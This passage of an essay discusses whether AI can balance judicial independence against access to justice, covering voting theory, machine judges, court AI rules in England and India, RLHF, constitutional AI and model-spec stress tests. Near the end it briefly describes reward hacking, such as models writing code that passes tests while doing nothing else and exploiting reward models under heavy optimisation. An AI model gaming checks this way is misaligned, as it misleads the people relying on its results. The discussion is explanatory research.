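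Many of them would disagree reasonably. The political philosopher John Rawls gave several reasons why careful and honest people reach different moral conclusions. The evidence is complicated, people give the same consideration different weight, moral terms are vague, and everyone judges partly from their own experience. A defence lawyer who has appeared before a frightened judge and a worker who has waited four years for unpaid wages may accept the same statistics and still disagree about the balance. Neither is making the kind of mistake the annotators made when they took bright spots on an underwater rock for separate objects.

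People on the losing side therefore need a reason to accept a decision they still think is wrong, and that reason is usually about who decided and how. People put up with laws they dislike partly because they had a vote and may win next time. Authority here means the right to settle a question for people who disagree with the answer. A rule about how far ministers may control judges needs far more authority than a labelling rule about mug handles.

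### Choosing principles fairly

In 2020 the philosopher Iason Gabriel argued that the main task for theorists of AI alignment is to find principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair after thinking about them, rather than to find the true moral theory and build it into machines. Training a machine on people's behaviour doesn't avoid this task, because someone has to decide whose behaviour to include, and the people included may be wrong.

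Gabriel considered three ways to find such principles. One is to look for principles that people already share, even if they hold them for different reasons, and his main example is human rights. This works well for establishing that courts should be both independent and accessible, since Article 6 of the European Convention already requires both. But it doesn't establish how much of one should be given up for the other, so a critic and a defender of Scotland's temporary sheriffs could both have endorsed Article 6.

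Another is Rawls's veil of ignorance, which asks what principles people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society. A minister who might turn out to be a defendant would have less reason to want judges he could dismiss. The veil removes self-interest, but people behind it can still disagree about risk. Suppose the scores for designs A, B and C in the earlier example measure how well two litigants fare, and you have an equal chance of being either one. You would choose A or C to get the best average result, since they average 0.55 against 0.50 for B, but you would choose B to guard against the worst result, as Rawls recommended.

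The third is to combine people's actual views, for example by voting.

Gabriel also doubted that engineers could first solve the technical problem and then add whatever values people had chosen. Reinforcement learning suits moral theories based on maximising some good, but it is less clear how to use it for rights that nobody may trade away. This matters for courts because the Scottish judges treated independence as a requirement that no saving in time could outweigh. A ministry that trained an adviser to maximise a total score would already have decided that a large enough saving could outweigh it.

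### Reasons to accept a machine's answer

In *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025), Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov say they think everyone an AI system affects should have good reason to accept its output, even on morally controversial questions. The reason may be epistemic, which supports believing that the output is right, or political, which supports accepting the output even if one thinks it is wrong. They argue that three leading methods of alignment provide neither kind of reason: crowdsourcing moral judgments, training on human feedback, and training a model to follow a written constitution.

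Suppose a company asked 10,000 people online whether courts should use judges on one-year contracts to shorten queues, and trained an AI adviser on their answers. If 60% said yes, the adviser would recommend the contracts. Few of those people will have thought about how a minister could use the power not to renew a judge's contract, so their answers are weak evidence that the contracts are a good idea. Nobody elected or appointed them to decide, either. With human feedback, the company also chooses the raters and usually tells them what to look for. A written constitution for the model at least lets outsiders read the principles. But if it requires the model to respect both independence and access, the model's training will determine what happens when they conflict, and the public has not authorised the constitution or the training.

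Courts can often meet the political half of this test, although the test as a whole may be too strict, since no court could convince every losing party that its judgment was right. A losing party had a chance to speak, received reasons, can usually appeal, and can campaign to change the law. A model specification could gain some of the same support if a legislature debated it, adopted it and could amend it. Schuster and Kilov conclude that accommodating moral disagreement is an open problem, which leaves room for such an arrangement. Their criticism applies most strongly to a company that settles the question by itself.

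### A vote on three court systems

Kenneth Arrow's theorem of 1951 limits what any vote can achieve. It concerns methods that turn individual rankings into a collective one. If there are at least three options and a finite number of voters, no method can meet all of these conditions:

- It produces a complete and consistent collective ranking, whatever rankings the voters hold. If X ranks above Y and Y above Z, then X must rank above Z.
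- If everybody prefers X to Y, the collective ranking puts X above Y.
- The collective ranking of X and Y depends only on how the voters rank those two.
- No single voter's preferences always prevail, regardless of what everyone else wants.

Majority voting fails the first condition. For example, a committee of three might have to choose between design A, which has a few secure judges, design C, which has many judges on short contracts, and design B, a compromise. All three members accept the adviser's scores but combine them differently.

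| Member | Method | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| First | Weighted sum, with 0.60 on independence | A, B, C |
| Second | Product of the scores, with access as the tie-breaker | B, C, A |
| Third | Weighted sum, with 0.48 on independence | C, A, B |

A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one, so there is no majority winner. If the committee votes on two designs first and then puts the winner against the third, whoever sets the order, such as a ministry that writes the agenda, can obtain any result. For example, starting with A against B leads to C, and starting with B against C leads to A.

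A vote on the courts need not be arbitrary. The theorem shows that no method works for every possible set of rankings, but many sets cause no trouble. Duncan Black had proved in 1948 that majority voting by an odd number of people is consistent if the options lie along a line and everybody likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. The three designs form such a line, from the most secure judges to the shortest queues. The cycle appears only because the third member likes the compromise least. If that member ranked B above A, B would beat both of the others. Disagreements about just two values may often meet Black's condition. Once people also care about cost or the quality of judgments, the options may no longer fit on one line.

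Another way to avoid the theorem's result is to drop the condition that the order of two options depends only on how voters rank those two. The Borda count does this by awarding points for each place in a voter's ranking, for example two for first place and one for second. Here it produces a three-way tie, and in other cases adding a fourth design can reverse the order of the first three. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell showed in 2023 that ordinary training on people's choices between pairs of answers combines their views in much the same way as a Borda count, so a developer may have chosen a voting method without realising it.

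The committee could also rate the designs from 0 to 10 and average the ratings. Arrow's theorem covers only rankings, so it doesn't apply. But an average is meaningful only if one member's 8 means the same as another's, so the members would need a common scale, just as comparing the two values requires one. Members could also gain influence over the result by exaggerating their ratings.

A designer who promises that a machine will follow the public's view still has to choose how to find out what that view is, and informed people can disagree about the method. Constitutions solve this problem by fixing a procedure in advance. They also prevent ordinary majorities from deciding some questions. Independent judges enforce these limits, which a majority could remove if it could set the judges' objective.

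### How machine judges could weaken the courts

Winter describes a gradual way in which this could happen, even if nobody intended it. His argument concerns machines that judge at least as well as people, and it runs:

1. These machines replace more and more human judges.
2. The judiciary loses democratic legitimacy because people no longer make its decisions.
3. Legislatures use this weakness to justify more specific laws, which leave the machines less discretion.
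4. Power moves from the courts to the legislature.
5. The courts become less independent.

Public pressure could speed this up. If a machine makes an unpopular ruling, voters may blame the legislature for writing a bad law or buying a biased machine. Winter thinks even parties that strongly support judicial independence might then give in and restrict the machine. He stresses that this isn't certain and could differ between, say, a European parliamentary system and an American presidential one.

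Winter reaches a similar conclusion to an earlier writer, Michaels, but for a different reason. Michaels feared that without human judges the legal profession would shrink, so that few people would notice when officials abused their power. Winter replies that people might turn their attention from sensational cases to the laws themselves, which could be an improvement.

The second step is an empirical claim. Judges in many countries never face an election, and people accept their rulings because of how they were appointed and how they explain themselves. A machine might keep some of that support if it cleared a ten-year backlog of cases. The third step also faces a practical obstacle. Legislatures can't remove all discretion by writing longer statutes, because cases keep arising that terms such as "reasonable" don't settle. Some of the discretion would probably pass to whoever trained the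 machine.

The final step needs an extra premise, because discretion and independence are different. A judge who applies a fixed penalty for parking has almost no discretion, but she is independent if no official can tell her to fine a particular driver. Reducing discretion harms independence only if somebody gains a way to influence cases. Winter himself cites research by Deng suggesting that judicial AI may have made judges in China more independent. One reason may be that a judge who follows a program's recommendation has an excuse to refuse a local official who wants a favour, though this protects the judge only from officials who don't control the program.

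### Who controls the objective

A government can influence human judges only through their hopes and fears about pay, promotion and dismissal. With a machine judge, it could change the objective or the training data instead. A ministry that could retrain its judge at any time would have much more control than Scottish ministers had over temporary sheriffs.

Only one of Lord Reed's two reasons for not relying on ministers' good behaviour applies fully to machines. A machine with no concern for its own future wouldn't be influenced by what ministers might do to it. But a government that stopped showing restraint would be more dangerous, because a single update could change the decisions of every court in the country. An update could also be hard to detect. If it made the machine slightly more likely to accept the government's evidence, each judgment might still look sensible.

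Legislatures, however, already write the law that judges apply. They set time limits, maximum sentences and rules of evidence, and few people think a judge loses her independence by following them. On this view, an objective function is a more exact kind of statute, and an elected parliament has a better claim to write it than anyone else.

This reply works for general rules, but judges also find the facts, interpret the words of a statute and apply them to particular people, and legislatures may not do all of this themselves. After the American Civil War, Congress told courts to treat certain presidential pardons as proof of disloyalty and to dismiss the pardoned people's claims for seized property. In United States v Klein (1871), the US Supreme Court held that Congress had no power to dictate the result of pending cases in this way. The boundary between changing the law and deciding a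 case isn't sharp. In Bank Markazi v Peterson (2016), the same court upheld a law that applied only to a single group of pending cases, identified by docket number. The majority thought Congress had changed the law, but two dissenting justices thought it had decided who would win.

A machine judge's objective would cover interpretation and fact-finding as well as the general rules. In the UNISON case, Parliament had given the Lord Chancellor, the minister responsible for the courts, a broad power to charge tribunal fees. The judges read that power as excluding fees that kept people from bringing claims, and Parliament did not control how they read it. If the Lord Chancellor's department had trained a machine judge, the department could have built in a generous reading of ministers' powers long before UNISON sued.

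Someone who favours machine judges could adapt the reply by proposing that ministers have no control over the objective. A legislature could publish the objective, require a vote for every change and let an independent body run the training, much as Scotland gave a tribunal the power to remove part-time sheriffs. This would remove a large part of the danger, but the independent body would still hold great power. If senior judges ran it, they would have power over every court below them, and judicial independence includes freedom from pressure by other judges.

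### Does a judgment need a human author?

People might object to a machine judge even if nobody misused it. Eugene Volokh, an American law professor, thinks they should assess it by the opinions it writes, not by how it produces them. In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), he proposes a test in which evaluators compare opinions without knowing whether a person or a machine wrote them. If the evaluators find the machine's opinions at least as persuasive as those of ordinary human judges, he argues, we should be willing to let it judge.

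How human judges reach their decisions is hidden too. Winter points out that the reasons in a judgment may be misleading, because people often rationalise decisions they made for other reasons. A machine could also help people whose claims no judge would otherwise hear, such as a worker who is owed £500 and can't justify the cost of a tribunal hearing.

Persuasiveness is a proxy, though, and a developer can train a system to be persuasive. India's chief justice, Surya Kant, warned that a fluent and convincing answer in legal research isn't necessarily accurate (Hindustan Times, *Ban on AI neither practicable nor wise, says CJI Surya Kant*, 2026). Volokh's evaluators could check the law and the logic in an opinion, but they would find it harder to check whether the judge had believed the right witness.

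The philosopher John Tasioulas thinks this approach pays too little attention to process. In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* (2023), he emphasises explainability, answerability and reciprocity. A losing party can ask for the judge's actual reasons, hold the judge responsible for them, and know that the judge lives under the same law. Tasioulas treats losing these things as a drawback of replacing judges with machines, but accepts that replacement may still be justified in some kinds of case. By contrast, Lord Sumption, a retired UK Supreme Court justice, thinks AI may help with large volumes of material but must never displace the human role of judging, according to Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*.

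*Introducing the "Hard" Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence* (Avery, 2026) separates this dispute from questions about accuracy, bias and transparency. Avery calls those problems "easy" because we can at least imagine solving them. The "hard" problem is whether a machine's output would have the authority of law even if it matched a human judgment word for word. One reason it might not is that due process, according to legal scholars such as Frank Pasquale, means being heard by a person with a duty to answer your arguments in good faith.

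Avery also offers an analogy. Suppose two apples look and taste identical, but you recognise only the first as food and have no urge to keep the second. He suggests that a reasonable observer might conclude that the second isn't really an apple, since apples normally produce those responses. Similarly, a text that people don't feel bound to respect may not be law in the full sense. Avery leaves this question open, and the analogy doesn't settle it, because people can fail to respect something out of prejudice. If a town refused to respect the judgments of its first woman judge, those judgments would still be law.

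The argument about being heard is better, but its importance depends on the case. Many people would probably accept a machine's decision about a parking fine if they could appeal to a person, but far fewer would accept one about custody of their children. A country could make the machine optional, which would give those who chose it a reason to accept the result. But the choice wouldn't be very free if the machine took a day and the human judge took four years.

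### Where courts now draw the line

In 2023 Colin Birss, a Court of Appeal judge in England, said he had asked ChatGPT to summarise an area of law and had put the paragraph it wrote in his judgment. Avery reports that Birss already knew the answer and found the tool "jolly useful". Three years later, as the lead judge for AI, he issued the policy for England and Wales.

The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (9 October 2026) allows AI to support judicial decisions but not replace them, and requires that its use always safeguard judicial independence. According to *England*, a Scottish Legal News report on the statement, AI may not determine outcomes or displace a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion. A steering group chaired by the lead AI judge must assess each new product before anyone uses it. Rose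 (2026), in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*, quotes the rule that the responsible judge must review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work, and remains fully accountable for it.

This policy answers Avery's hard problem by keeping a human author, at least formally, and it leaves judges largely in control of the tools. But some tasks in the pilots, such as summarising documents and building chronologies, can affect a decision before the judge starts to reason. For example, checking every sentence of a summary will not reveal that it leaves out an awkward email.

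Indian courts have a much stronger reason to want help. Telangana Today's *More than 5.64 Crore cases pending across Indian courts* (2026) reports a backlog of 56.4 million cases in July. In the district and lower courts, 81,275 cases were more than 30 years old, according to Bar and Bench's *26 cases pending in Supreme Court for 30+ years*. The German broadcaster DW reports that hundreds of thousands of people are in prison awaiting trial.

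The Supreme Court of India's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026) address both judicial independence and access to justice. The court published them as a draft for comment in June, and the Hindi newspaper Jagran still described them as a draft in an article of 24 November. The same article reports that the Kerala High Court already requires courts across the state to use an AI tool to record witness testimony.

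The draft makes AI "strictly subservient" to human judgment, but it also creates a presumption in favour of adopting tools that improve access to justice or reduce delay. Anyone who refuses or restricts a tool must give written reasons. The draft then sets limits that no authority may relax:

| Permitted, with approval and supervision | Prohibited |
|---|---|
| Transcription and translation | Reaching any judicial outcome by algorithm alone |
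| Legal research and summaries | Scoring people for bail, flight risk, reoffending or credibility |
| Scheduling hearings and prioritising cases | Predicting the behaviour of parties or witnesses |
| Assessing the performance of courts | Using unexplainable systems where they may materially affect someone's rights or liberty |

Like a law that stops ministers from dismissing judges at will, these prohibitions protect independence without anyone having to decide how much it is worth. But the ban on risk scores also prevents Indian courts from using a model like the one in the New York bail study, which might help them release more prisoners awaiting trial without increasing crime, if it worked on Indian data. The drafters have therefore made a choice between values, though a defensible one, given how readily a busy judge might defer to a score.

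The line between judging and administration involves other such choices that are easy to miss. The draft classes scheduling as administrative and lets approved tools set the order of cases and help assign judges. The order of cases determines how long people wait, and in Canada control over which judge hears which case is part of judicial independence. A scheduling tool could therefore affect both waiting times and judicial independence without deciding any cases.

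The draft would give power over these tools to a national body of mainly judges and experts, with at least one government official. India's chief justice would nominate most of its members and set the terms for removing some of them. This would protect the courts from ministers better than a ministry's own system would, but it would also give the chief justice considerable influence over how every other judge works.

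Both countries rely on human review, which takes time. If judges spent ten minutes checking AI output for each case in India's backlog, they would need 9.4 million hours, or more than 6,000 years of work for one judge at 1,500 hours a year. The Indian draft allows two exceptions that would reduce some of this work. An officer accountable for a tool may skip verification after recording reasons in writing, and administrative tools that the court's AI secretariat has certified as reliable need no prior check.

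## Learning the balance from cases and written principles

Both the English policy and the Indian draft leave decisions to human judges, who weigh values without a formula. A developer could therefore propose training a machine on judges' decisions, or on people's opinions of its answers, so that nobody has to write down how to balance judicial independence and access to justice.

A model might learn to balance judicial independence and access to justice from cases, just as segmentation models learn to label cars from examples without a definition of a car. This is a serious objection to the contrast between labelling images and balancing legal values.

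### How people's choices become a score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback builds an objective out of people's choices. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used it to train the simulated robot that learned a backflip from people's choices between pairs of short clips. A neural network learned to give each clip a score that would explain those choices. If r_A and r_B are the scores of clips A and B, the method assumes that people choose A with probability

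exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

Equal scores predict that people will choose A half the time. If A leads by 1 point, the predicted share rises to 73%, and if it leads by 3 points, to 95%. Training adjusts the scores to minimise cross-entropy, the same formula used to compare a segmentation model's probabilities with the correct labels. Meanwhile, the robot practises behaviour that raises its score.

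Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to GPT-3, a language model made by OpenAI, in three steps:

1. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
2. The contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Nine ranked answers make 36 pairs. A separate reward model learned from the pairs to predict which answer a contractor would prefer.
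3. The language model answered about 31,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning adjusted it to get higher scores from the reward model.

In its basic form, the third step maximises the average value of

r(x, y) − β·log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives that answer, and π₀(y|x) is the same probability for the model as it was after the first step. The second term penalises the model for drifting far from π₀, and β sets the size of the penalty.

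The contractors preferred the answers of the largest model trained this way to GPT-3's about 85% of the time, and nobody had to define a good answer. But training still needed a single number for each answer, so the method does produce a formula, which a network learns from data and nobody can read.

### What a single score leaves out

The score reflects how often people choose an answer, not how strongly they feel or why. Training on it can also turn a modest majority among raters into a near-certain recommendation from the model. Suppose 60% of raters prefer advice to keep the secure court, with its permanent judges and twelve-month queue, and 40% prefer advice to adopt the quick court, whose judges depend on ministers. Advice to keep the secure court then scores about 0.41 points higher. If the model starts out equally likely to give either answer and β is 0.1, the formula above is at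 its maximum when the model recommends the secure court 98% of the time.

Some rater disagreement is carelessness. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), researchers comparing summaries agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs and 80% on the easiest, but about 95% of the time after discussing the comparisons. Discussion doesn't always produce this much agreement. The nine Canadian judges in *R v Jordan* heard full legal argument about unreasonable delay and still split five to four over numerical ceilings, so a developer can't get reliable labels on every subject by paying for more discussion.

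Christiano and colleagues let people say that two clips were equally good or that they couldn't compare them. An answer of "equally good" trained the network to give both clips the same score. The researchers left the pairs that people couldn't compare out of the data. Leaving them out does no harm when the task is a backflip, but on Chang's view of hard choices, the pairs that people can't rank may be the ones that matter most. The network will still score both options in such a pair, and one score will almost always be higher.

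Perfect agreement among raters wouldn't prove that they had judged well. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) warns that when the people who supplied the training data rate a model highly, this shows only that the model has learned to satisfy them. Their ratings may miss what the designers care about, and training encourages the model to exploit quirks in how people rate.

Ouyang and colleagues also had to rank values in their instructions before the contractors' choices could teach the model anything about them. During training, they told contractors to put helpfulness first when a user asked for something potentially harmful. In the final evaluation, they told contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, saying that this was what they really cared about.

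### From written principles to a reward

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic replaced part of the human feedback with written principles. They started with a model that would help with almost any request. When a user asked how to get into a neighbour's wifi, it recommended an app. The researchers instructed the model to criticise its answer, naming anything harmful or illegal, and then to rewrite it. The new answer advised against the idea. They repeated this four times for each prompt, choosing at random from 16 principles each time, and trained a fresh model on the rewritten answers.

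The second stage resembles training on human feedback. The new model writes two answers to a prompt, and a separate feedback model compares them using one randomly chosen principle. One principle is to choose the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The feedback model's probabilities for the two answers, such as 0.7 and 0.3, become the label. A reward model learns from about 183,000 of these comparisons, mixed with about 135,000 human comparisons of helpfulness. Reinforcement learning then trains the new model to write answers that the reward model scores more highly.

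In tests, people judged the resulting models less harmful than equally helpful models trained on human feedback. The principles are also much easier to inspect than tens of thousands of individual ratings. But the principles influence the final model only through the score during training, so their effect depends on how the feedback model applied them.

Choosing principles at random also resolves conflicts between them without anyone having to decide how. Suppose a constitution for a court adviser has one principle about judicial independence and one about access to justice. The feedback model gives the secure court a probability of 0.9 under the first principle and 0.2 under the second. The average is 0.55, so training favours the secure court. With three principles about access and one about independence, the average would be 0.375, and training would favour the quick court. The number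 of principles on each subject therefore acts as a weight, even if nobody thought of it as one. Bai and colleagues say that many of their 16 principles were quite similar and that they chose them in an ad hoc way for research.

They also found that too much training made the models harsh, or made them add stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers to hostile prompts. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help, as did limiting the feedback model's confidence. When the feedback model reasoned step by step before choosing, it nearly always assigned its choice a probability close to 1, and the trained model's answers became more extreme. The researchers therefore kept the feedback model's probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6. They could make these corrections because anyone reading the answers could see what was wrong. But if a court adviser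 recommended secure appointments too often, people would disagree about whether it was overreacting.

### Law as the source of the answers

Under both methods, a company chooses the raters or the principles, which raises the problem of authority. Some legal scholars suggest that machines should learn from law instead.

*Law Informs Code* (Nay, 2023) starts from the same problem as the work on incomplete contracts, which is that nobody can say in advance how good every action would be in every situation. Nay proposes that machines should learn from legal texts how people apply standards to new events, and learn society's values from public law. He accepts that law partly reflects who held power in the past, but thinks it is still the most legitimate record of a society's values, because surveys and developers' beliefs lack an authoritative procedure for combining people's views.

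Under this proposal, court judgments would serve as reference labels. They have an advantage over opinion polls because a judgment counts as the correct legal answer even for people who think it mistaken. But there are few judgments about how much independence a court needs, and they can change the law suddenly. A model trained on Scottish law in October 1999 would have found a statute that allowed temporary sheriffs and 28 years of courts operating under it. An answer based on that record would have been wrong a month later. A legislature that asks for advice on court reform also wants to know what the law should be. Existing law can rule out some designs, but it doesn't determine which of the others to adopt.

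*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) focuses more on how judges reason, and pairs two theories of judging with two ways of aligning models.

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought a judge should first find the interpretations that fit past decisions, and then choose the one that shows the law in its best moral light. Caputo compares the first step to a model's initial training, in which it learns the patterns in a huge body of text, and the second to constitutional AI, which uses principles to favour some answers over others. He thinks constitutional AI should also borrow Dworkin's higher-order principles for resolving conflicts. One such principle is that political decisions should mainly respect majority opinion, but much less when serious constitutional rights are at stake.

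The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks judges mostly reason by analogy from one case to the next. This lets them reach "incompletely theorized agreements", in which people accept the same result for different reasons. Caputo pairs this with case-based reasoning, in which a store of decided cases guides the model. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (Caputo, 2024) had already sketched how to combine principles with cases. A person chooses a principle such as fairness, a language model generates situations where the principle might apply, and the person says which outcomes match what they meant. Researchers then look for cases that people with different principles agree on.

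Learning from cases as well as written principles would improve on using principles alone, since cases show how people understand the words. It could also avoid some philosophical disputes. Antonio Lamer valued judicial independence as a means to impartiality and Lord Prosser was inclined to value it for itself, but both would presumably have objected if a minister had dismissed a judge in the middle of a trial.

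As Sunstein concedes, analogies need a theory of which similarities matter. A machine that compared the European cases in Starrs v Ruxton by length of appointment would have had trouble explaining why judges with longer terms could be less independent. Lord Reed could explain it because he knew what independence was meant to prevent. Dworkin's method has a similar gap, since he accepted that when principles conflict, each judge relies on a personal and partly instinctive sense of the law. Caputo suggests that a machine could draw on how its society handles such conflicts, but says that researchers still need to find out how to build higher-order principles into a model. People who disagree about how much delay to accept will often disagree about the cases too, which leaves no shared result to learn from.

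### Law as a minimum

Kolt and colleagues survey this field, which they call legal alignment. They divide it into three approaches: making AI systems comply with the content of law, using legal methods to interpret their instructions, and borrowing legal structures such as the duties that agents owe to the people they represent. They think law has better ways of reconciling values than most AI specifications do, such as balancing tests and proportionality. But the example of the temporary sheriffs shows that proportionality organises an argument without supplying the grades that decide it.

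However, they call compliance with the law "necessary, but not sufficient", because the law does not address many moral questions, and they add that strict compliance can be unjust or harmful. This minimum would be useful for a court adviser. After the Starrs judgment, it would have stopped a machine from recommending judges whom ministers could dismiss at will, but it would not have settled whether the Scottish Parliament should choose five-year terms or how many part-time sheriffs it should allow.

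Even a minimum standard such as obeying the law is hard to specify. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, criticises a proposal by Cullen O'Keefe and others to design AI agents that refuse to break the law. A machine that follows the letter of the law may comply technically while defeating the law's purpose. One that follows the spirit has to work out the purpose and act on it, which she says "collapses back into value alignment". If so, replacing human values with law doesn't avoid the difficulty of specifying values.

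She is right that following the spirit of a law takes moral and social judgment. But this judgment is narrower than deciding what is good in general, because the text, earlier cases and the legislature's stated aims rule out many answers. A machine could identify the purpose of a speed limit without a view about what makes a good life. The two kinds of judgment are harder to separate when a law has several conflicting purposes. The tribunal fees that UNISON challenged had several purposes, and a machine could not have worked out from the spirit of the law how large a fee they could justify in a legal system that also protects access to courts.

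Kolt and colleagues suggest that machines might adopt what Hart called the internal point of view, treating law as a standard to live by instead of an obstacle. A machine with this attitude would search less for loopholes, but it would still have to choose the fee, as would a conscientious official with the same attitude.

### Testing a specification for contradictions

Developers' model specifications raise the same problem, and researchers can test these documents on a scale no court could match. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) started with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. They drew 150,000 random pairs and had language models write requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. In one, a user wants a paragraph promising the board, with no caveats,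 that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs. The team also wrote versions in which the user leaned towards one of the values. After removing failed attempts and near-duplicates, they had about 300,000 varied scenarios.

Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered them. For each scenario, Claude 4 Opus described a range of possible answers, from 0 for strongly opposing a value to 6 for strongly favouring it, and then placed each model's answer on the scale. The researchers calculated the standard deviation of the 12 scores for each of the two values, took the larger as the measure of disagreement, and counted 1.5 or above as high. For example, disagreement is 1.5 if six models score 5 and six score 2.

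In more than 220,000 scenarios, at least two of the models disagreed significantly. In more than 70,000, nearly a quarter of the total, most of the models diverged substantially. These disagreements alone don't show that any document is faulty, since companies may want their models to behave differently. The researchers therefore examined five OpenAI models that shared one published specification. Three models from different companies judged whether each answer complied with it, and an answer failed if most of the judges rated it non-compliant or ambiguous.

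| Sample of 1,000 scenarios | All five answers comply | At least one fails | All five fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.1% | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all 12 models | 39.3% | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the OpenAI models | 17.9% | 82.1% | 5.1% |

If the five OpenAI models disagree strongly, and so try different approaches, but all fail, there may be no answer that satisfies the specification. Zhang and colleagues found cases like this. The specification tells models to assume that users have good intentions, but also to avoid providing dangerous information. When a request could come from a legitimate researcher or from someone planning harm, either helping or refusing can violate one of these principles. All five models failed in 9.7% of the scenarios with the strongest disagreement, compared with 0.7% of those with the weakest.

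The document was also too loose in places. When a user in danger asked how to build weapons for self-defence, every OpenAI model refused to explain how to make a gun. Some suggested safer ways to stay protected and others offered no alternatives, yet the judges found that all of them complied with the document.

The judges often read the specification differently. Any two agreed on between 68% and 77% of answers. Their overall kappa was 0.42, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. In one case, a parent wanted a home-school science course without evolution or climate change, and a model supplied one. OpenAI's o3 judged that this complied because the course contained nothing false, but Claude 4 Sonnet judged that leaving out two well-established theories violated the requirement of factual accuracy. The phrase "factual accuracy" isn't specific enough to determine which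 was right, just as the West Point students couldn't work out from "exceeding the speed limit" how many tickets to issue.

The results don't show how often ordinary users run into such conflicts, because the researchers built the scenarios to produce them. Outright contradictions also seem fairly uncommon, since at least one of the OpenAI models complied about 95% of the time even when the models disagreed strongly. A developer could use the failures as a list of repairs, much as a legislature amends a statute after a surprising case. Kolt and colleagues note that OpenAI's specification already ranks rules by a "chain of command" and that Anthropic tried to give more guidance on conflicts in its revised constitution of 2026. These repairs should work well where the developer knows what it wants and forgot to say it. To repair a conflict between judicial independence and access to justice,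 the developer would first have to decide how to balance them.

### Knowing what people value

People who worry about advanced AI have long argued that human values are too complicated to specify. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) imagined a device that grants wishes literally. Your mother is trapped in a burning building, and you wish for her to be far away from it. The gas main explodes and throws her body clear. You could add that she must be alive, and then that she must be uninjured, but you would always have left something else out.

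A modern language model can identify the explosion as an outcome you didn't want. Matthew Barnett discussed the implications in a 2023 post, *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. GPT-4 seemed to follow directions and respect moral constraints fairly well, and people were debating whether this should make MIRI's researchers more optimistic. Barnett argued that specifying human values had turned out to be easier than those researchers expected. He stressed that he wasn't accusing them of having thought that AI would fail to understand those values. If GPT-4 can judge outcomes about as well as an ordinary person, a programmer can ask for its verdict and use that as the objective. Barnett treated whether a machine would care about the result as a separate question.

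Yudkowsky replied that MIRI's concern had always been how to make a machine pursue values, which is different from making it understand them. Others argued that a specification good enough for everyday judgments could still fail when a much more capable system searched for whatever scored highest on it.

Image recognition offers some evidence for this last reply. In 2015 Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune took a network that was good at recognising objects in photographs and searched for images that would raise its confidence. It labelled some patches of what looked like static as animals such as robins and cheetahs, with more than 99% confidence. The network was accurate on ordinary photographs but not on images selected to raise its confidence. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found a similar pattern in 2022 with language models. They used a large reward model in place of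 human raters and trained smaller ones to imitate it. As they optimised answers to score higher on a smaller model, the scores from the large model first rose and then fell.

Barnett's point still partly holds despite these results. Asking a language model for a verdict is a far better specification than a wish about distance from a building, and a system that searches only lightly may never reach the answers the model misjudges. Asking for a verdict also largely solves the problem of the robot and the vase, since a language model was trained on what people have written about breaking vases.

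The court designs are different because there is no single human verdict on them for a model to report. A programmer who asks for one will get the view of some group, some compromise between groups, or whatever view the model's training happened to produce. This would be true even of a model that understood people perfectly and could explain to a defence lawyer why a worker with unpaid wages cares more about shorter queues, and to the worker why the lawyer cares more about secure judges.

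### Why training favours answers that a program can check

Developers also have a strong alternative to learned scores when a program can check the answers. They can skip the raters and the reward model and give 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model it had trained this way on problems with checkable answers, including mathematics and programming. The model's accuracy on a demanding American school mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. DeepSeek avoided neural reward models at this stage because it found that models may learn to exploit them in large-scale training.

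Developers can run a checker like this millions of times, and training a model against it mostly produces better answers. The model can still exploit the checker, for example by writing code that passes the tests and does nothing else, but developers can add more tests. Image masks share some of this advantage because a program can score them instantly once people have drawn the reference masks.

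For open-ended tasks, developers increasingly use rubrics. An expert or a model writes a list of things a good answer should do and gives each a weight. Another model then checks the answer against the list. If w_j is the weight of item j, and c_j is 1 when the answer satisfies it and 0 when it doesn't, the reward is

Σ w_j·c_j / Σ w_j

Anisha Gunjal and colleagues tested this approach in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025). On a set of medical conversations, their best method did up to 28% better, in relative terms, than training on a single overall grade from a judging model. Breaking a vague judgment into smaller questions evidently helps. Doctors can agree that an answer to someone with chest pain should tell them to call an ambulance, even if they disagree about how good the whole answer is.

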